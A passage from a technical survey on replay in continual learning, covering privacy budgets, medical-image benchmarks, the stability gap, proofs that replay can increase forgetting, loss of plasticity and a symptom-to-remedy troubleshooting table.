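The noisy count works less well when classes are spread thinly over many tasks. When half of the CIFAR-100 classes were spread evenly over all ten tasks, the class sums reached 44.2% accuracy with the noisy count at ε = 1, compared with 73.2% with a public list.

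These guarantees also assume that each person's data appear in only one task. If a patient returns for scans every year, each new task that includes their scans adds to their privacy loss. With ε = 1 per task, ten appearances could add up to ε = 10 under the simplest accounting.

Reported budgets also differ in what they cover. In *Canonicalized Stable-List Replay for Private Federated Continual Learning over Language-Model Embeddings* (2026), participants share noisy summaries for replay. The ε covers those summaries but not the model updates that participants also send, so a real system has to account for both. *Forget What's Sensitive, Remember What Matters* (2025) varies the budget within a text according to how sensitive each token seems. The protection then depends partly on that judgement, and details that look harmless separately can identify someone when combined.

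### Storing nothing: a test on medical images

The simplest remedy is to store no patient images. *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* (Verma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 such methods in class-incremental learning. One medical dataset contained retinal scans in four classes. The model first learned healthy eyes and abnormal blood-vessel growth, then diabetic swelling, then drusen (small deposits under the retina). The other medical dataset had nine classes of colon tissue, split into three tasks. The table shows the average accuracy over tasks for some of the methods. EFT (efficient feature transformations) adds components for each task and infers the task at test time. GPM (gradient projection memory) restricts the direction of weight updates.

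| Method | Retinal scans | Colon tissue | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 33.3 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| EWC | 31.5 | 29.2 | 32.5 |
| LwF | 44.8 | 25.2 | 32.9 |
| GPM | 41.2 | 39.5 | 36.5 |
| EFT | 43.2 | 66.8 | 60.7 |
| Plain generative replay | 35.8 | 22.0 | 31.5 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 62.0 | 35.2 | 64.7 |
| Joint training | 90.8 | 89.3 | 88.0 |

The best method on retinal scans trails joint training by 29 points, and the best on colon tissue, a different method, trails it by 22. Brain-inspired replay does little better than sequential training on colon tissue.

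The 62.0% for brain-inspired replay on retinal scans is also misleading. It is an average that counts each task equally, although the first task had two classes and the others one each. The final model correctly classified 97.1% of the drusen images and 78.4% of the diabetic swelling images, but only 10.5% of the images from the first task, which included all the healthy eyes. Each class had 250 test images, so the accuracy over all images was about 49%. By the same calculation, EFT scored 48% and GPM 54%, so brain-inspired replay was not the best method by that measure, and none of these models would be accurate enough for clinical use.

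Verma and colleagues did not measure privacy leakage. They call the methods privacy-preserving because none of them stores patient images, and suggest that keeping knowledge in a model's weights makes extra measures such as differential privacy unnecessary. The evidence on memorisation contradicts this, since membership inference needs only the trained model. Their comparison is also dated because it did not include class averages computed with a large pretrained encoder, which a hospital could now try first.

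## Checking whether replay worked, and when it makes forgetting worse

Average accuracy at the end of training can hide severe forgetting along the way. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained a network with experience replay on the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet, five classes at a time, and tested it after every training step. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy on each earlier task, averaged over those tasks, was 0.5%. Accuracy on each of these tasks had fallen almost to zero at some point, then partly recovered.

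An average can also hide uneven losses, like those of the retinal-scan model in the previous section, or a failure to learn the new task.

### What to log, and how often

De Lange and colleagues call the 0.5% figure the average minimum accuracy. They also define a worst-case accuracy, which takes in the current task k:

worst-case accuracy = (1/k) × accuracy on task k + (1 − 1/k) × average minimum accuracy

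On Mini-ImageNet this was 4.1% after the 20th task, which implies an accuracy of about 73% on the newest task. So the network learned new tasks well but temporarily lost accuracy on the old ones. For data without clear task boundaries, one suggestion is to log the largest drop in accuracy within a short window. On Mini-ImageNet, the largest drop in a task's accuracy within ten steps averaged 57 points.

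Infrequent testing misses much of the drop. The table shows the average minimum accuracy, in per cent, at different testing intervals. Mini-DomainNet is a domain-incremental benchmark with 126 object classes in four styles, such as paintings and sketches.

| Steps between tests | Split MNIST | Mini-DomainNet | Split Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 77.4 | 11.0 | 1.4 |
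| 100 | 91.3 | 15.8 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 91.3 | 16.5 | 3.6 |

A sample of 1,000 test examples per task gave almost the same results as the full test sets. A sample of 100 exaggerated the drops in accuracy, because a search for the largest drop also picks up random dips. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 points with 100 examples and 1.6 with 1,000. If there are no test examples to spare, training examples can still give a warning, though they also exaggerate the drops.

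Testing at every step takes a lot of computation. With ten tasks and 1,000 examples each, one test takes 10,000 forward passes, about 13 times the computation of a training step on 256 images. Since the sharpest drops come just after a new task begins, a reasonable schedule is to test at each of the first 50 steps and every 100 steps after that. For a task of 5,000 steps, this adds about a quarter to the computation. A second machine can test saved copies of the model while training continues.

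The log should contain:

- accuracy or loss on each earlier task and, in classification, on each class
- accuracy on the new task, next to that of a fresh network trained on the new task alone
- the loss on stored examples and on old examples outside the buffer
- the sizes of the new-task gradient and the replay gradient, and their dot product

Checking whether replay worked also takes two reference runs, one with joint training and one without replay, with the same number of steps. The run without replay is needed to tell whether replay made forgetting worse. As when comparing selection rules, a fair comparison needs several random seeds and buffers.

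### The stability gap

De Lange and colleagues named this sharp, temporary loss of old abilities the stability gap. They found it in task-, domain- and class-incremental learning, and explain it by splitting the gradient into two parts:

g = α g_new + (1 − α) g_replay

The gradient on old data, g_replay, is close to zero when a new task begins and grows only as the weights move away from the old solution. The new task's gradient is large from the start, so the first updates follow it almost entirely, even if α gives it little weight. Once g_replay has grown, the network starts to relearn what it has lost, so replay works partly by reversing forgetting that has already happened.

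How much damage the first step does depends on its size η and on the curvature H of the old loss:

change in L_old ≈ ½ (αη)² g_newᵀ H g_new

Doubling the step size quadruples the damage, so a high learning rate at the start of a task is risky.

Other methods have the same weakness. The penalty in elastic weight consolidation is zero until the weights move, and the distillation loss in learning without forgetting is zero until the outputs change. GEM, which uses stored examples to constrain updates, had a larger gap than plain replay on Split MNIST. Methods that give each task its own part of the network avoid the gap, because later training never changes that part.

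The gap between final and minimum accuracy is much larger when tasks differ more. In one test, a network learned MNIST digits at three rotations. Increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by only 6.6 points, but average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

A temporary loss may not matter if nobody uses the model during training, but it matters a lot for a robot that learns while it works. De Lange and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls the data stream could cause such losses on purpose. If the new ability can wait, the simplest protection is to keep using the old model until the new one has recovered.

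### Why a better buffer cannot remove the gap

The gap can persist however large the buffer is. As the first section noted, Hess and colleagues found it even when replaying all the old data. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same for reinforcement learning. De Lange and colleagues did find that storing everything made the drop smaller and that small buffers weakened the recovery. But even with a perfect estimate of the joint loss, g_replay is near zero at the switch.

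Hess and colleagues concluded that the path of training needs to change as well as the loss. They proposed keeping the joint loss but optimizing it with the gradient projection from GEM or A-GEM. They registered their hypotheses and methods before running the experiments, and expected a smaller gap, faster learning and better final accuracy.

The table shows average minimum accuracy followed by final average accuracy, in per cent, for the versions with several passes through the data. In Domain CIFAR, the model has to identify the broad category of an object, and each task uses a different member of each category.

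| Benchmark | Replay | Replay with GEM | Full replay | Full replay with GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 83.1 / 91.9 | 84.1 / 93.7 | 86.7 / 97.5 | 87.5 / 97.8 |
| Domain CIFAR | 33.2 / 48.6 | 7.2 / 23.9 | 42.9 / 52.4 | 42.2 / 52.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 12.4 / 22.8 | 0.0 / 7.1 | 22.5 / 32.2 | 2.8 / 16.5 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 8.6 / 16.9 | 0.0 / 4.7 | 16.5 / 28.1 | 0.0 / 3.3 |

GEM's projection helped a little on rotated digits but often made results much worse on photographs. Training with it also took more than four times as long (252 seconds against 59 in one test). A-GEM's version added almost no training time but made no significant difference anywhere.

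The algebra suggests why A-GEM did so little. It changes the update only if the joint gradient points against the replay gradient. With N tasks and the usual weights, that requires:

g_new · g_replay < −(N − 1) ‖g_replay‖²

The joint gradient already includes the replay gradient, which usually offsets any conflict. In the single-pass version of Domain CIFAR, A-GEM never changed an update.

That version had no clear stability gap to remove, and neither did the other single-pass tests on photographs. These runs used a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the runs in the table, which fits the idea that large steps cause much of the damage. Training in a single pass does not prevent the gap on its own, since De Lange and colleagues found large gaps in single-pass training on both Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10.

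### Changing the output layer or the timing

Part of the gap comes from the output layer. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 2,000 stored images, then used the same features to classify test images both with the trained output layer and by the nearest class mean. The "drop" in the table is the largest loss of accuracy on an old task, as a percentage of its accuracy before the new task began.

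| Benchmark | Drop, output layer | Drop, means from buffer | Drop, means from all data | Final accuracy, output layer → means from buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 54.0 | 23.9 | 13.9 | 25.5 → 35.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 63.0 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 21.0 → 31.1 |
| ImageNet-100, 5 tasks | 61.6 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 40.5 → 52.2 |

Classifying by class means cut the drop by more than half and raised final accuracy by about ten points, so the features had kept far more information than the output layer could use. But Łapacz and colleagues tested only at the end of each pass through the data, so they would have missed the sharpest drops. The output layer also can't be the whole cause, because De Lange and colleagues saw a gap with elastic weight consolidation in task-incremental learning. Each task there had its own output layer, so the damage must have come from the shared layers.

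A different remedy is to introduce the new task gradually. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, published in July 2026, start each task with the old loss and shift to the new one over τ steps:

L = (1 − a) L_old + a L_new, with a = min(step/τ, 1)

For a network that has to keep its old skills, one method gradually raises the weight of new examples from zero and never removes the replay. If new and replayed examples should end with equal weight and the increase takes 100 steps (τ = 100), new examples have a weight of 0.05 after 10 steps and 0.5 after 100. This prevents the new gradient from dominating while the replay gradient is still near zero. On Split CIFAR-10, the method substantially reduced the drop in performance after each task switch. In related tests, neither a learning-rate warm-up nor the extra data per step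 could explain its benefits.

It is less clear whether closing the gap improves the finished model. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) adjusts how strongly the network's units respond to their inputs when tasks change. This reduced the gap, with and without a limited buffer, but did not improve final performance. By contrast, *STABLE* (2026) introduces an optimiser that pulls the weights back more strongly after a task change, and reports substantially better retention than with Adam, a standard optimiser. For now, the reliable reason to reduce the gap is that people or machines depend on the model during training.

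### How replay can increase forgetting

The stability gap is mostly temporary, but replay can also leave a model worse off at the end of training. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting*, prove this for linear regression, under assumptions that ought to suit replay:

- The labels contain no noise, and one set of weights w* solves every task, so y = w* · x throughout.
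- Each task has too few independent examples to determine all the weights, so many solutions fit it.
- Training starts from zero weights. On each task, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to the weights it started from.
- Forgetting is the squared error on each earlier task's examples, averaged over those tasks.

Let e = w − w* be the error in the weights. Training on a task removes the part of e that lies along the task's inputs and leaves the rest unchanged:

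e_after = P e_before

P is the projection onto the task's null space, which contains all directions at right angles to its inputs. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Take three inputs and a set of true weights:

x₁ = (1, 0, 0), x₂ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, x₃ = (0, 1, 0), w* = (0, 1, −1)/√2

Suppose there are 11 tasks. The first contains x₁ and x₂, the next nine contain only x₁, and the last contains only x₃. The correct outputs for x₁ and x₂ are both 0, which zero weights already give, so the first ten tasks leave the weights unchanged. At that point the error is e = −w* = (0, −1, 1)/√2.

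**Without replay.** Training on x₃ sets the second coordinate of e to zero:

e = (0, 0, 1)/√2, so x₁ · e = 0 and x₂ · e = 1/√6

The squared error on x₂ is 1/6. Only one of the ten earlier tasks contains x₂, so average forgetting is 1/60.

**With x₂ replayed in the last task.** The only direction at right angles to both x₂ and x₃ is q = (1, 0, −1)/√2. Since q · e = −1/2 before training, the projection gives:

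e = −q/2 = (−1, 0, 1)/(2√2), so x₂ · e = 0 and x₁ · e = −1/(2√2)

The squared error on x₁ is now 1/8. All ten earlier tasks contain x₁, so average forgetting is 1/8, which is 7.5 times as much as without replay.

Replay corrected the error on x₂ by moving the weights along x₂, which introduced an error on x₁ because the two overlap. The new error is smaller than the old one (1/8 against 1/6), so replay would have helped if there were only two tasks. It does harm here because x₁ is much more common than x₂.

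The effect of replay depends on which examples are replayed. Replaying only x₁ changes nothing, while replaying both x₁ and x₂ removes all the error, because the three inputs together determine every weight. Checking once for the example most damaged by the new task would lead to replaying only x₂, which makes forgetting worse. Choosing at random also increases forgetting on average. If the buffer holds all 11 old examples, ten of which are x₁, replaying one at random gives expected forgetting of 0.027, compared with 0.017 for no replay.

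Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove a version for any number of tasks, T. There are sequences in which forgetting shrinks in proportion to 1/T without replay, but replaying one particular example during the last task keeps it above a fixed level. All the inputs have the same length, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusually large ones. They see a parallel in human memory, where recalling some items in a category can make people more likely to forget the others.

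### Random examples and nearby tasks

That theorem depends on an unlucky choice of replayed examples, so Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also study replay that picks old examples at random. Each task's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution on the task's own subspace, and forgetting is the expected error on fresh inputs. The researchers prove that for some pairs of tasks, random replay still increases forgetting on average. This holds even if the number of replayed examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, although the proof requires it to stay below about a fifteenth of that number.

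The reason is geometric. If each task leaves only one direction free, and θ is the angle between the two free directions, forgetting is proportional to:

sin²θ cos²θ

Forgetting depends on the angle between the directions the two tasks leave free. It is zero at 0 and 90 degrees and largest at 45. In the three-weight version of the proof, the first task leaves a line free and the second leaves a plane about 7 degrees from that line, so there is little forgetting. Replaying one random example reduces the plane to a line, which usually lies somewhat further from the first task's line, so the angle moves towards 45 degrees and forgetting increases.

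The proof establishes that expected forgetting rises by at least 40% in this case. The exact calculation gives almost a fourfold increase, from 0.016 to 0.062, where the maximum is 0.25. The relative increase is large, but forgetting was slight to begin with and remains far below the maximum. Replaying a second example would almost always eliminate the forgetting.

They also give two conditions under which replay can't do harm:

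- The model forgets nothing without replay, for example because the tasks' inputs are at right angles. The replay gradient is then zero.
- There are two tasks, and the smallest angle between their null spaces is at least 45 degrees, or ‖P₂P₁‖ ≤ √2/2. Replaying any number of random examples then never increases forgetting on average over random true weights.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a pair of tasks that fails both may still benefit from replay.

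Replay can also increase forgetting when tasks contradict each other. In the linear formula by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, from the section on budgets, more replay always reduces forgetting if the tasks share the same best weights. It can have the opposite effect if the best weights are unrelated, with ‖w₁‖² equal to 1 and ‖w₁ − w₂‖² equal to 2. With 3,000 parameters and 1,000 examples per task, forgetting then rises from 0.67 without a buffer to 0.72 with 500 stored examples and 1.00 with all 1,000. The formula assumes that the model must fit both tasks' labels exactly, which distorts the weights when the labels disagree. Real training rarely forces an exact fit to contradictory labels, so this example shows that conflicting data can be a problem but is less useful for predicting how much forgetting will rise.

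### Does it happen in neural networks?

Replay can also worsen forgetting in neural networks, at least small ones. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on regression tasks built like those in the proof, first with 3 input dimensions and then with 50. In both cases, forgetting rose with a few replayed examples and fell with more, as in the linear model.

In the next experiment, a network learned upright MNIST digits and then the same digits rotated by 45 degrees, with one upright image replayed. Over 80 runs, replaying a 4 reduced forgetting by about 3%. Replaying a 5 made little difference on average, but in many runs it made forgetting worse than without replay.

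The clearest case of harm came from class-incremental learning with four digits. Replay always helped when the network learned 0 and 1 before 6 and 7. But when it learned 0 and 6 before 1 and 7, replaying two images caused a statistically significant increase in forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more images. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues suspect that the boundary between 0 and 6 is sensitive to which images the network replays because the two digits look so alike.

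In practice, replay risks making forgetting worse when the buffer is very small and the model would have remembered the tasks fairly well anyway, so these results are not a reason to avoid it in general. Forgetting stayed below about 8 points in both digit sequences even without replay, whereas a model trained sequentially on the usual five-task Split MNIST forgets nearly everything from earlier tasks. The harm also disappeared with four images.

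### When replaying everything still fails

In the linear examples with shared weights, replaying all the old data removes forgetting completely, but theory for neural networks is less reassuring. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) studies a two-layer network that learns a sequence of task-incremental, two-class problems by training on all the data so far. Each input consists of a signal that determines the label and random noise. The network can fit the training data by learning the signal or by memorising the noise, but only the signal helps with new examples.

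Related tasks can reinforce each other's signals. Let s_p be the signal-to-noise ratio of task p, and A_pk the overlap between the signals of tasks p and k, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. After m tasks, the support for task k depends on:

S_k = Σ_p s_p³ A_pk, summed over tasks 1 to m

Because the ratios are cubed, strong tasks count for far more than weak ones. Ding and colleagues ran a simulation with ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the overlap between tasks is 0.3, the weakest task contributes 0.001 to its own support, the middle one adds 0.0024 and the strongest adds 0.0081. The network can therefore improve on a task it failed to learn at first when a strong related task arrives later. If later tasks are unrelated and their noise dominates, the network can forget a task it had learned, even while it replays all of that task's data.

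In a simulation with weak signals and an overlap of only 0.01, the network learned the first task and then forgot it under full replay. Raising the overlap to 0.3 or 0.7 reduced the forgetting. Putting the strongest task first also helped the weaker ones, provided the tasks had enough in common. If the order of tasks can be chosen, it may be worth starting with the task with the cleanest data.

The theorem is less useful for predicting which outcome will occur. Under the paper's assumptions about noise and initial weights, any case that meets the condition for forgetting also seems to meet the condition for retention. The theorem therefore shows that each can happen at some point in training, and the simulations are better evidence about when each does.

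Ding and colleagues also assume that signals never conflict. Wan, Ren and colleagues (2025) study conflicting signals in a similar model in *Understanding the Forgetting of (Replay-Based) Continual Learning via Feature Learning*. Forgetting is benign if the angle between two tasks' signals is acute or slightly obtuse. It is harmful if the angle is strongly obtuse, meaning that evidence for a class in one task is evidence against it in the other. Replay widens the range of angles at which forgetting stays benign. These angles are between signals, so they can't be compared directly with the 45-degree condition for null spaces. Wan, Ren and colleagues recommend storing examples at a moderate angle to the class's typical example, and report that this worked on real data too.

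### When replay slows new learning

A model can also keep its old skills because it has hardly learned anything new. *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026) trained a controller on a simulated hopper, swimmer and walker in turn. The method tries random changes to the controller's weights, and the replay budget was 12, 192 or 288 of these trials. The smallest budget protected old skills poorly, the largest held back learning on later tasks, and the middle one gave the best balance.

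Patil and colleagues found a similar harm in a test where only the new task mattered. A network learned 100 versions of CIFAR-10 in sequence, with either the pixels or the labels rearranged each time. Using old data briefly at the start of each task improved accuracy on the new one, but using it throughout the task made accuracy much worse. When they adapted an ImageNet model to other styles of picture, using the old loss for only the first 5% to 25% of training preserved much of the ImageNet accuracy that ordinary finetuning lost. Replay can therefore taper off if old skills matter less than new ones.

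Poor learning on a new task can have causes other than too much replay. Networks that train on many tasks in sequence can gradually lose the ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes failing to fit the new training data from fitting them but doing badly on unseen examples. One cause is that the effective learning rate has decayed too far, and raising it again can restore much of the ability to learn new features.

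The evidence on whether replay contributes to loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn new material, is mixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a language model on six tasks, with and without replaying data from earlier tasks. Plasticity declined in both runs, but faster without this replay. Both runs also replayed some general text, so the comparison tests only the effect of replaying the earlier tasks' data. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) found that transformers with replay did not lose plasticity at all and improved as they trained on more tasks. Simple feedforward and recurrent networks failed to learn with the same replay, so the result may depend on the architecture.

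Three short training runs on the new task can separate the possible causes. They need the same number of new examples and a tuned learning rate:

- a fresh network, with new data only
- the current network, with new data only
- the current network, with new data and replay

If the second run does clearly worse than the first, the network has lost plasticity. If only the third does badly, the replay weight is too high, the tasks conflict, or the model lacks the capacity for both. Marek and colleagues found this capacity limit in small, heavily trained language models. A slight fall in accuracy on the newest classes may only mean that the network is less biased towards them, as in He and colleagues' results.

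### From symptom to remedy

The table starts from what the log shows. Several causes can be present at once, so it makes sense to change one thing at a time.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old accuracy drops just after a switch, then recovers | Stability gap | Test at every step for the first 50 steps | Phase in the new loss or lower the early learning rate; keep the old model in service meanwhile |
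| Loss is near zero on stored examples but high on other old examples | Overfitting to the buffer | Compare the two losses after each task | Store more varied examples; use augmentation |
| Accuracy is high on stored activations but low on fresh ones | Representation drift | Run a few old inputs through the current network | Refresh the activations or freeze the lower layers |
| The model often mistakes old classes for new ones | Bias in the output layer | Classify the same features by class means | Correct the bias or keep using class means |
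| Forgetting is worse with a small buffer than with none | Replay shifts errors to other old examples | Compare with a no-replay run over several random buffers; check the loss on each class | Replay more examples, covering the classes that got worse |
| The new task goes badly, but improves without replay | Too much weight on old data, or conflicting tasks | Try several replay weights; look for similar inputs with different labels | Lower or taper the weight; resolve the conflict or supply the task label |
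| The new task goes badly even without replay, but a fresh network learns it | Loss of plasticity | Compare the current network with a fresh one on new data only | Raise the learning rate again, or retrain from scratch on old and new data |
| Every replay weight sacrifices either old or new skills | Too little capacity | Repeat with a larger model | Use the larger model or separate components |
| Old skills fade even though all the old data are replayed | Weak signals and unrelated later tasks | Train a fresh network jointly on all the data | If joint training works, change the task order or retrain jointly; if not, improve the data |
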